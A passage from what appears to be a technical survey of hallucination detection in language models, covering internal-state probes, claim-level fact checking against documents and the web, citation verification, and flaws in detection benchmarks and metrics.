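A probe can also be trained to predict whether a model's answers would vary, which doesn't require labeling answers as right or wrong. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, sampled ten answers to each training question, computed their semantic entropy, and divided the questions into high- and low-entropy groups. They then trained a logistic classifier to predict a question's group from the activations of a single answer. Once trained, the probe needs no further samples. A version that uses the activations at the last token of the question can estimate the entropy before the model starts to answer.

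On the kinds of questions used in training, semantic entropy probes detected errors about as well as probes trained on correctness. On unfamiliar sets of questions, the semantic entropy probes' AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher on average, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest this is because uncertainty is a property of the model itself, whereas a probe trained on correctness may learn shortcuts, such as which subjects the model tends to get wrong. Sampling ten answers still worked better than either kind of probe. Like semantic entropy itself, semantic entropy probes also miss errors that the model always repeats.

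### Attention to the source document

When a model works from a supplied document, its attention weights show how much it draws on the document and how much on its own earlier text. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, turned this into a detector of ungrounded statements. Each layer has several attention heads, which weight earlier tokens in different ways. For each head and each new token, the method computes

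lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

For each attention head, the method computes the ratio A(context) / (A(context) + A(new)), where A(context) is the head's average attention per token of the prompt (which includes the document) and A(new) is its average per token the model has written so far. If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to 100 prompt tokens and 0.4 to 20 new ones, the averages are 0.006 and 0.02, and the ratio is about 0.23. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so it produces that many ratios per token. The method averages each head's ratio over a passage, and a logistic classifier learns how much weight to give each head.

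Chuang and colleagues compared the lookback detector with probes on ordinary activations. They trained both on summarization and tested them on question answering, and vice versa, scoring spans of eight tokens. The lookback detector had an AUROC of 0.66 in both directions, against 0.56–0.59 for the activation probes. On the task used in training, the activation probes did better, at 0.95–0.97 against 0.85–0.87. Attention ratios therefore seem to carry less task-specific information but more that transfers to other tasks, although an AUROC of 0.66 is still weak.

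Attention heads don't correspond by position across models. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared the lookback ratios of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, on the same hallucinated token, and found a correlation of only 0.04 between heads in the same position. Its detector learns from the attention maps of several models and gives the same score regardless of the order of heads within a layer. Once trained, it can score answers from a new model without new labels, though it needs access to that model's attention weights. It outperformed the other methods tested in this setting.

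### Removing the keyword that decides an answer

Some errors occur even though the model has learned the relevant facts. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) attributes many of these errors to competing associations. In one example, a model was asked whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton played with the All-Stars. The model chose Clapton, possibly because its training linked him more strongly with the record label.

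Tong and colleagues express the competition as odds:

P(right) / P(wrong) ∝ [π(r) / π(w)] × [P(x | r) / P(x | w)]

Here r and w are the associations that lead to the right and wrong answers, π is the strength each acquired in training, and P(x | r) and P(x | w) measure how closely each matches the wording of the question, x. If the wrong association is four times as strong and the wording favours the right one by two to one, the wrong answer leads by two to one. The formula relies on simplifying assumptions about how training frequencies carry over to answers. To support it, the researchers trained three models further on facts about fictional people. The more often the training data linked a person with a fact, the more the model favoured that person when the fact appeared in a question.

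One detector changes the question put to the model as well as reading its activations. It neutralises one keyword at a time and measures how far the model's preference shifts between its chosen answer and an alternative. It then removes an influential keyword and repeats the test on the remaining ones. If the original answer was wrong, removing the misleading keyword often leads the model to favour the right answer, whereas if it was right, removing the decisive keyword tends to leave the model undecided. A classifier learns to distinguish these patterns.

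On questions where Llama-3.1-8B knew the relevant facts, the method's AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.67 for SAPLMA and 0.52 for semantic entropy. It fell to 0.79 when the test included questions where the model might lack the facts. On mathematics problems, where errors can arise over many steps, the method's AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.81 for a detector based on activations. The full method also requires an alternative answer and many runs of the model per question.

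### What a probe may be reading

A probe that separates right from wrong answers may be detecting truth, the model's familiarity with the subject or its own uncertainty, or the style of the text. These usually occur together, so a high AUROC can't show which one the probe is detecting, though some experiments do separate them.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated whether an answer is true from whether it comes from a learned association. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is wrong, but the two names often occur together in its training text. A model that invents a birthplace for an obscure person has no such association. To tell these two kinds of error apart, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger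 than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as driven by an association.

Each probe was trained on equal numbers of correct answers and errors of one kind. On Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token's activations had an AUROC of 0.69 for errors driven by a strong association and 0.93 for errors without one. On Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.63 and 0.92. The number of Wikipedia page views for the subject, which requires no access to the model, gave an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama's errors without a strong association. Much of the probe's success on these errors could therefore come from detecting that the subject is obscure. This fits other research that has found internal features marking whether a name is familiar to a model.

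Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether it is right. Their evidence is strong for short factual completions by the two models they tested, but an AUROC of 0.69 is better than chance. Errors driven by associations made up about 16% of Llama's errors overall and about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects, which may be the ones users ask about most.

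SAPLMA's results are harder to explain by familiarity with the subject alone, because a subject such as hydrogen is equally familiar in a true sentence and a false one. But the true sentences pair things that are more likely to have appeared together in training, so a probe could succeed by recognising familiar pairings. This would fit one of Azaria and Mitchell's examples, in which their probe gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a 99% chance of being true but gave only 5% to "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which uses a rare word for the same thing.

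Kossen and colleagues found more direct evidence that probes can track uncertainty. When they added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained with such passages. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* found that many detectors do best on answers that openly express uncertainty, which it does not count as hallucinations. Among uncertainty-based methods, those using internal states were best at detecting errors that recur under every phrasing. Probes may therefore catch some consistent errors that sampling misses, even if they struggle with those based on strong associations.

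Style and question type can also inflate results. Kossen and colleagues traced one very high score to a dataset with many yes-or-no questions. Answers to these have few possible meanings and so tend to have low entropy, which means a probe could do well by recognising the type of question. Rathmayr and colleagues found that response length alone gave an AUROC of 0.66 on their test responses. When they compared only responses of similar length, their probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explained little of its performance.

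### New subjects and closed models

Probes often lose accuracy on new subjects. With Llama-2-7B, SAPLMA reached 92% accuracy on cities but 69% on chemical elements. Rathmayr and colleagues took probes trained on RAGTruth and tested them on another collection. The AUROC was 0.84–0.94 on question answering but only 0.64–0.70 on summaries, although RAGTruth also contains summaries. Probes therefore need testing on the intended task before use.

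A probe's weights are specific to one model and one layer, so a new model needs a new probe, but researchers can often reuse the labelled text. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on Mistral-Small-24B performed about as well when they trained it on labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B as when they trained it on Mistral's own.

When a model is closed and its activations can't be read, researchers can instead probe an open model that reads the finished text. Rathmayr and colleagues gave four open models the source documents, the question and the response, and trained a probe on each. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.88–0.89 on 2,700 test responses by six other models. In contrast, *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found none of 22 methods better than chance on a smaller sample from RAGTruth. Asking the four open models whether the response contained anything unsupported gave AUROCs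 of 0.42–0.73, though Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one prompt.

The probe on the largest open model had an AUROC of 0.81 on responses by GPT-4 and 0.82 on those by GPT-3.5-turbo. Its default threshold worked poorly for both because only about a tenth of their responses contained errors. Leaving a model's responses out of the training data lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02, but all six models date from 2023, and errors in newer models' responses may be harder to detect.

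Checking facts without a source document depends more on which facts the open model has learned. Obeso and colleagues found that probes worked nearly as well on other models' text as on their own model's, usually within 0.02–0.04 AUROC. But all the probes did worse on text by larger models, perhaps because smaller models have not learned some obscure facts that larger models state correctly. An open model that has learned less than the closed model it is used to check may therefore flag correct answers as errors.

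## Checking claims against documents and other evidence

A detector that uses activations is limited by what some model has learned. Checking an answer against documents avoids this limit, but it requires finding the right documents. The user's own documents can show whether the answer is grounded in them, and an encyclopedia or the web can be used to check facts.

A single sentence often contains both true and false statements. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found both in 40% of the sentences in biographies that ChatGPT wrote. Many methods therefore split an answer into atomic claims and check each one.

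### One answer from start to finish

Suppose someone asks a model who discovered penicillin, and it writes: "Alexander Fleming was a Scottish bacteriologist, born in 1881. He discovered penicillin at St Mary's Hospital in London in 1928, perhaps the happiest accident in medicine. He received a Nobel Prize in physics in 1945 and died in Paris in 1955."

A language model first splits the text into claims, such as "He died in Paris". It then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, replacing "He" with "Alexander Fleming", because a search for "He died in Paris" would find nothing useful. It drops "perhaps the happiest accident in medicine" because that is an opinion. The software then retrieves passages about Fleming, and a model compares each claim with them. According to the passages, his prize was in physiology or medicine and he died in London.

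| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Alexander Fleming was Scottish. | Supported |
| Alexander Fleming was a bacteriologist. | Supported |
| Alexander Fleming was born in 1881. | Supported |
| Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin at St Mary's Hospital in London in 1928. | Supported |
| Alexander Fleming received a Nobel Prize in 1945. | Supported |
| Alexander Fleming's Nobel Prize was in physics. | Not supported |
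| Alexander Fleming died in 1955. | Supported |
| Alexander Fleming died in Paris. | Not supported |

FActScore, the method by Min and colleagues, scores an answer y by the share of its claims that have support:

f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ 1[a is supported by C]

Here A is the set of claims in the answer, |A| is the number of claims, and C is the source of knowledge, such as Wikipedia. The bracket is 1 if C supports the claim a and 0 otherwise. The Fleming answer scores 6/8, or 0.75. A model's FActScore is its average score over the prompts it answered.

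The score depends on how finely the software splits the text. The claim about penicillin contains three facts: the discovery, the place and the year. Splitting it into three supported claims raises the score to 8/10, or 0.80, although the answer hasn't changed. Keeping the opinion as a ninth, unsupported claim would lower the original score to 6/9, or 0.67. Belikova and Rykov therefore warn that scores from different splitting rules are not interchangeable.

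The formula also assumes that every claim is clearly either supported or unsupported, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these conditions reasonably well. Medical advice would not, because the formula would count a wrong dose the same as a wrong date, even though the wrong dose matters more.

Min and colleagues first had people check the claims, which cost about $4 per biography. The average score was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity, which combines a language model with a search engine. An automated version came within two percentage points of these scores when the researchers picked the best variant for each model. But wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out in these averages, so even random verdicts would have missed InstructGPT's score by only 7.5 points.

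### Searching the web for evidence

Wikipedia works well for checking biographies but lacks the evidence to check many other claims. SAFE, a method from 2024, uses Google Search instead. It splits an answer into claims, rewrites vague references, discards claims that seem irrelevant to the question, and checks the rest against search results. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE was slow, taking 35 minutes per 100 claims with GPT-4 when run one at a time, and that its relevance check discarded some checkable claims. It also split text too finely, turning one passage into separate claims that Longwood House is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world.

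A cheaper source of evidence may be enough for some purposes. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE's procedure. Its counts of supported claims correlated with the original's at 0.93, and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82.

VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, extracts claims from each sentence using the sentences around it, so it can replace pronouns. It skips opinions, advice and fiction. Annotators preferred its claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query and checks it against the titles and short extracts of up to ten results.

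A model could earn perfect precision by writing one safe sentence, so VeriScore also rewards answers that contain more supported claims:

P = S / |A|, R = min(S / K, 1), F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

S is the number of supported claims, and K is the median number of claims across all the tested models' answers to prompts of the same kind. If K is 12, the Fleming answer has P = 0.75, R = 0.5 and F1 = 0.60. The finer split would raise F1 to 0.73, unless the same splitting rule also raised K. The method remains in use, for example in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs it with GPT-5.

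*VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster version of VeriScore. For a typical answer of 14 sentences, VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract 23 claims, then 23 searches and 23 calls for verdicts, which together take about 100 seconds. VeriFastScore searches once per sentence, and a specially trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters then lists and judges all the claims in one pass. It is 6.6 times as fast, and its scores for whole answers had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's. The two agreed less well on individual claims, where VeriFastScore reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict, gave 18% a different verdict and missed 15%. It may therefore be adequate for comparing models but less so for identifying which sentences to distrust.

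Another way to save money is to search only when necessary. Vinod (2026) describes a system in which a small model first checks each scientific claim against a supplied extract. The system searches the web only if support for the claim is uncertain, and it searches only authoritative sites.

### Entailment models and passage classifiers

A small model can check a claim when the source document is available. An entailment model takes the document and the claim and estimates whether the document supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Many entailment models are based on BERT, whose original version could process only 512 tokens at a time. With that limit, longer documents have to be split into pieces, and a claim may be checked against a piece that doesn't contain the relevant evidence.

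*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) avoids cutting up the text or splitting the answer into claims. Its classifier reads the documents, question and answer together, up to 4,096 tokens, and estimates the probability that each token of the answer is unsupported. The software then joins neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into passages. In one labelled example, the source says that the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%, but the answer says "highest 75%", so the classifier should mark those words.

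Kovács and Recski trained and tested the classifier on separate parts of RAGTruth, the collection of answers with marked errors. They calculated F1 with the formula above, but here P is the share of flagged answers that are flawed, and R is the share of flawed answers that the detector flags. The larger version, with 396 million parameters, had an F1 of 79%, compared with 63% for a prompted GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4-turbo caught 98% of the flawed answers, but only 47% of the answers it flagged were flawed. The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on answers of the same kind. Its F1 was only 60% on summaries, and 59% overall when it had to mark the flawed passages rather than just flag the answers containing them.

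Such a classifier needs labelled training data for each language. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) describes adding Icelandic and Danish to the seven languages that LettuceDetect already supported. The project used a language model to write answers with labelled errors. This avoids human annotation, but the errors may not match those that models make naturally.

### Language models as judges

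An LLM judge needs no special training. The software sends it a prompt containing the claim, the evidence, and a question about whether the evidence supports the claim, then reads the reply. If the judge's token probabilities are available, the software can instead compare the probabilities of "True" and "False". Judges are easy to adapt to a new task, but their verdicts can change with the wording of the prompt, so users need to test how well those verdicts agree with those of human raters.

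*A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs* (Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis) found that 17 of 50 studies used LLM judges. In 11 of the 17, the judge had no outside evidence and relied on a model's internal knowledge. This approach resembles P(True), except that the judge may be a different model from the one that wrote the answer.

The table compares what the methods need and cost. The dollar figures are from 2023 and 2024, and prices have since changed.

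| Method | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human checking for FActScore | Annotators and Wikipedia | About $4 per biography |
| Entailment model | Source document | One run of a small model per claim |
| LettuceDetect | Source document and labelled training answers | One GPU checks 30–60 answers per second |
| VeriScore with commercial models | Web search and a large model | About $2.60 per answer |
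| VeriFastScore | Web search and a trained 8-billion-parameter model | About 15 seconds per answer |
| LLM judge | A prompt, and preferably evidence | At least one run of a large model per verdict |

### When the evidence is missing or wrong

A verdict of "unsupported" often means only that the search found nothing decisive. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with Google results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and were inconclusive for 42%. VeriScore labels both of the last two groups "unsupported", so most of the claims it gives that label could be true. Language models performed worse when the researchers asked them for three separate verdicts instead of two.

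One claim was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search extract mentioned both the period and the tigers, and the researchers found no evidence for or against it after an extensive search. Other claims need more than a matching sentence, such as the claim that winning a karate championship in 1968 "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a great martial artist. Evidence that he won and that he had this reputation doesn't show that the win strengthened it. Splitting the claim into those two facts would make both easy to verify but leave the causal link unchecked.

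Sources can also be wrong. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 of Perplexity's claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. In one case, Perplexity had copied an error from a Wikipedia article that contradicted itself. In three others, the annotators had made a mistake, usually because the evidence was on a different Wikipedia page from the one they had read.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

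A judge may accept a false claim because it has learned the same falsehood as the model that wrote the claim, or lacks the same fact. Bestetti and colleagues raise this concern but don't measure it. Min and colleagues provide some evidence for it. They asked ChatGPT to judge claims in model-written biographies without any documents. ChatGPT gave its own biographies a score of 90%, compared with a human score of 58%. It gave those by InstructGPT, also from OpenAI, 82%, compared with a human score of 42%. It gave those by Perplexity, which had used a search engine, 75%, close to the human score of 72%.

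These results fit the idea that related models share gaps in their knowledge, but ChatGPT may also have accepted any claim that sounded plausible. Passages from Wikipedia made its scores more accurate, lowering them to 65% for ChatGPT and 48% for InstructGPT, but both were still too high.

### What an answer leaves out

Claim checks can't detect omissions, because they examine only what the answer contains. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England. It explains that she lost her place in the line of succession when her father annulled his marriage, and that her half-brother became king. Every claim may be correct, but the biography never explains how she regained her place and became queen, which is essential to the account.

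Leaving things out can even improve the score. If the Fleming answer omitted his death, five of its six claims would be supported, and its precision would rise from 0.75 to 0.83. VeriScore's R penalises short answers, but it counts all claims equally, so a few trivial facts can make up for a missing essential one. Finding an omission requires a separate list of what the answer should include.

### Whether a cited work exists

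Many systems now cite their sources, which a checker can consult, but the presence of a citation is little indication that a sentence is supported. In Min and colleagues' test, Perplexity attached citations to 36% of its supported sentences and 38% of its unsupported ones.

Web addresses are the easiest citations to check. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested addresses cited by ten systems. Between 5% and 18% did not work, depending on the system. The researchers then looked for old copies of these pages in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. They concluded that a page with a saved copy had once existed, and counted the other addresses as invented. Invented addresses made up 3–13% of all those cited. This method can count a real address as invented if the archive never saved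 the page.

Rao and colleagues also gave three models a tool that performs these checks, so they could replace bad addresses before finishing an answer. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of addresses, often because sites blocked automated visits. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged.

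Scholarly references are harder to check because databases have gaps and a reference may be only partly wrong. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found problems with 33.

| Tool | Problem references found, of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
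|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged about half of the sound references. The test was small, but the false alarms had common causes, such as errors in extracting references from PDF files and works missing from the databases.

*CiteAnchor* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that raised far fewer false alarms on a different, larger test. Using GPT-5.6 Luna, the tool found 378 of 467 faulty references and wrongly flagged 54 of 2,889 sound ones, for an F1 of 0.84. The same model without search also raised 54 false alarms but found only 120 of the faulty references. An earlier tool, CiteAudit, reached almost the same F1 with another model. It found more of the faulty references, 444, but raised 149 false alarms.

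CiteAnchor checks a reference's title, authors and other details separately, and distinguishes a contradiction from missing information. A database record that gives no journal, for example, doesn't contradict the journal in the reference. When the researchers replaced these steps with a single verdict by the model on the same evidence, F1 fell by about 20 points. Of the 423 faulty references they examined more closely, they traced 252 to a real work. In 185 of these, only the listed authors were wrong, so many "hallucinated" references point to real works but give false details.

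### Whether the source supports the statement

A citation can link to a relevant page that doesn't support the cited statement. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with citations. Software matched each citation with the text it was meant to support and fetched the cited page, and an LLM judge compared the page with the text. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the cited statements, depending on the model.

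As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported statements fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

These figures may overstate the problem. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may have applied to only some of them. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures, and the researchers had adjusted it using only 50–100 human-reviewed verdicts. Even so, the gap between relevance and support is large enough that checking links alone gives false reassurance.

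### Whether the model used the source

A model can write an answer from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree with it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. The citation is correct, since the document supports the statement, but unfaithful because the model didn't get the statement from the document. Comparing the statement with the document can't reveal where the model got it.

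Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how a model chooses its citations in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B five passages and asked it to answer a question with one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from a sentence in the answer into a passage that the sentence had not cited, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary.

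The model switched its citation to the altered passage for 14–15% of sentences on two Wikipedia-based question sets, 9% on a third and 3% on a set based on web pages. The added words caused these switches, because the model would have repeated its original citations without them. Wallat and colleagues reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but they used a much larger model and a somewhat different procedure.

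The test shows that models sometimes cite a passage because its words match, not because it best supports the answer. It can't show that the remaining citations are faithful, because a model that answers from memory may still cite the same passage both times. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search models that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct final answers. These models' citations moved about as often as the original model's, so the training did not noticeably improve faithfulness, although the test could have missed changes smaller than about seven percentage points.

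## How the accuracy of detectors is tested

Researchers measure a detector's accuracy with a benchmark, which consists of a set of answers, a label marking each answer as hallucinated or not, and a rule for comparing the detector's output with the labels. Scores depend heavily on the benchmark and how researchers use it. SAPLMA, the probe by Azaria and Mitchell, had an AUROC of 0.46 on RAGTruth in one 2026 study and 0.70–0.78 in another. Belikova and Rykov therefore treat a score as a property of the detector and the benchmark together. They compare benchmarks by where the errors come from, what the labels distinguish, and what unit of text each label covers.

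### Where the errors come from and what the labels record

Some benchmarks, such as RAGTruth, collect errors that models make naturally. Others provoke errors. PsiloQA withholds the passages a model needs to answer, and HaluEval-Wild selects real user queries that are likely to cause mistakes. A third group contains errors written deliberately. For *HaluEval* (2023), ChatGPT wrote wrong answers, and a filter kept those that were hard to recognise.

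Natural errors are most like those a detector would meet in use, but researchers can't control their number or kind. Provoked errors over-represent the kind of failure the set-up encourages. *HalluLens* (2025) warns that the difficult cases in HaluEval 2.0, a later benchmark, may make hallucination look more common than it is in real use. Purpose-written errors let researchers balance right and wrong answers, but a detector may learn to recognise the style of the program that wrote them.

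Benchmarks also differ in how detailed their labels are. HaluEval marks an answer as hallucinated or not. RAGTruth separates statements that conflict with the source document from those that have no basis in it, and obvious cases from subtle ones. When there are only two labels, a detector that catches every contradiction but misses every unsupported addition can get the same score as one that does the opposite.

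### How to score a marked passage

A further problem with benchmarks that label passages is that people disagree about where an error begins and ends. In the sentence "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes, both in chemistry", an annotator might mark "both in chemistry" while a detector marks only "chemistry". A metric that requires identical boundaries gives the detector 0. Intersection over union takes the number of characters that both marked and divides it by the number that at least one marked, which gives 9/17, or 0.53. A metric that checks only whether the detector's passage lies inside the annotator's gives 1.

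Belikova and Rykov show that the same prediction can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotations mark characters, words, entities or sentences, and on the metric that goes with each.

They also tested six metrics on 154 English answers from Mu-SHROOM, a benchmark that keeps each annotator's markings separate. They treated one annotator's markings as a detector's output and scored them against those of the other annotators. The table shows five of the metrics. The middle column covers 376 cases in which the annotator's markings lay inside the wider region covered by the others' combined markings. The last column comes from a stress test that marked a single character in each error.

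| Metric | Narrower marking inside a wider one | One character per error |
|---|---|---|
| Identical boundaries (F1) | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| DetEval-1D, which requires most of the region | 0.281 | 0.014 |
| Intersection over union | 0.503 | 0.031 |
| Character F1 | 0.605 | 0.057 |
| Span Coverage F1, which requires only containment | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Belikova and Rykov propose the last metric for cases where a narrower marking is as valid as a wider one. The stress test revealed a weakness in this metric, which gave a perfect score to output that covered 3.1% of the marked text. Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting it alongside a measure of overlap.

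The same test indicates how high a detector could reasonably score. Each annotator's markings were compared with the majority view of the others, and the average F1 was 0.29 when boundaries had to match exactly and 0.65 when scored by character. A detector with these scores would agree with the annotators about as well as they agree with one another, even though the scores look low.

### Prompts that contain the answer

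A benchmark is more seriously flawed if it contains a clue that gives away the label. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu examined 22 detection methods, 12 open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, and six benchmarks. They report that four of the benchmarks (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions) put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. A detector that reads activations may then pick up differences in wording between the two answers, which are unrelated to whether the model would have made the mistake.

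To measure this, they built a baseline that has no access to the model and compares only the words of the answers, giving more weight to rarer words. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They flagged any method that scored within 0.05 of this baseline as possibly exploiting the wording. The exact calculation is unclear, because the printed formula compares the wrong answer with the right one and so gives the same value whichever one is being tested.

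Hussain and Kantarcioglu also introduced a probe called DRIFT, which reads how activations change between four of the model's upper layers. It had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval in the original format. When the model wrote its own answers to the questions, the AUROC fell to 0.62. The leaked answer probably accounts for much of this fall, but not necessarily all, because the errors also changed from ones that ChatGPT had written to ones that the model made itself, which may be harder to detect.

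The leak depends on how researchers use a benchmark. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests, describes HaluEval prompts that contain either a factual or a hallucinated answer. *CHORD* (2026), which presents a detector, gives the model only the source passage and the question, and uses the hallucinated answer only to judge what the model writes. A HaluEval score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say what was in the prompt.

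The two remaining benchmarks, RAGTruth and HaluBench, do not put the answer in the prompt. On HaluBench, DRIFT and SAPLMA both had an AUROC of 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 across the 12 models. Most methods that need no labelled training answers scored 0.50–0.68. On RAGTruth, Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 and that none was significantly better than chance.

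### Contradictions in the PARALLAX results

The main results table contradicts that last claim. It lists an AUROC of 0.78 on RAGTruth for a method that measures how much activations vary across ten sampled answers, and 0.39 for PRISM, a probe that first prompts the model to consider whether the text is true. The study describes using a fifth of its 500 RAGTruth responses for testing. A detector that guesses at random would usually score between about 0.38 and 0.62 on 100 responses, so the 0.39 could be due to chance, but the 0.78 can't plausibly be explained that way. If that figure is right, activations carry a useful signal on RAGTruth, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

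Other figures also conflict. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main table and 0.89 in an appendix. On HaluBench, the word-comparison baseline scores about 0.50 in a diagram but 0.77 in the table. The second discrepancy matters because a probe's 0.91 is a much smaller improvement over 0.77 than over 0.50.

The study is also narrower than its totals suggest. Llama-3.3-70B is the only model on which it tested all 22 methods. On the other 11 models, it tested only DRIFT, a variant of DRIFT, SAPLMA and SelfCheckGPT, using two benchmarks. The baseline's success is convincing evidence that wording can reveal labels, but the study gives much less support to the claim that most detectors fail regardless of the model.

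### The same detectors on shared answers

Researchers usually test their detectors on different models, prompts and answers. OpenHalDet, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, instead has 16 detectors score the same answers. Its 17 datasets cover question answering, summaries, mathematics, code and the use of software tools. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters generate the answers, and the benchmark repeats some of the tests with a 70-billion-parameter model. Detectors that compare samples all use the same five samples per question. When a dataset supplies known wrong answers, only the judge that assigns the labels receives them.

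The results on RAGTruth differ sharply from those of Hussain and Kantarcioglu. The table gives AUROCs for methods that both studies tested.

| Method | Hussain and Kantarcioglu, one model | Li and colleagues, range over four models |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.46 | 0.70–0.78 |
| PRISM | 0.39 | 0.60–0.80 |
| MIND, a probe trained without human labels | 0.51 | 0.63–0.84 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.49 | 0.51–0.74 |
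| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 0.54 | 0.61–0.71 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.54–0.73 |

Both studies used RAGTruth, but they tested detection on different responses. Li and colleagues had each model write new responses and used GPT-4o-mini to label them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used RAGTruth's human labels, so they apparently gave their model responses that older models had written. That alone doesn't prevent detection, since the probes by Rathmayr and colleagues did well under the same conditions. But Hussain and Kantarcioglu may have used too little training data. They had roughly 400 responses, far fewer than Rathmayr and colleagues used.

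Some of the OpenHalDet scores may be too high. None of the 544 AUROCs in its main table is below 0.50, although detectors with no real signal should fall below that about half the time. This pattern would arise if the software reversed the scores of any detector that ranked answers the wrong way round. For example, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's activation-variance method scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA, which becomes 0.73 when reversed. They suggest the score was low because the errors there are popular myths, which the model repeats with little variation. Reversing a score is legitimate if researchers choose the direction on separate data, but choosing it on the test data makes a useless detector seem slightly better than chance. This could explain scores in the low 0.50s but not SAPLMA's 0.70–0.78.

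Li and colleagues found that no group of detectors was best in every test. On Llama-3.2-3B, the average AUROCs for methods using only text, those using token probabilities and those using activations were all about 0.66. SAPLMA's AUROC was 0.93 on tool use by Llama-3.1-8B but 0.57 on summaries by Llama-3.2-3B. Semantic entropy averaged only 0.58–0.62 across the datasets, partly because these include long mathematical solutions and computer code. On trivia questions it reached 0.71–0.79, but perplexity, computed from the mean token probability of a single answer, scored higher on all four models, at 0.76–0.91.

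Despite their differences, both studies rank SAPLMA, a simple probe from 2023, among the most accurate methods overall. This suggests that some of the gains reported for later, more elaborate detectors come from the conditions of their own tests.

### Labels based on shared words

A benchmark's labels may be wrong. Labelling thousands of new answers by hand is expensive, so many researchers automatically compare each answer with a short reference answer. A common measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. The score is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the fraction of the answer's words that are in this sequence and R is the same fraction for the reference. Some researchers label an answer as hallucinated if it scores below 0.3, while others set the threshold at 0.5.

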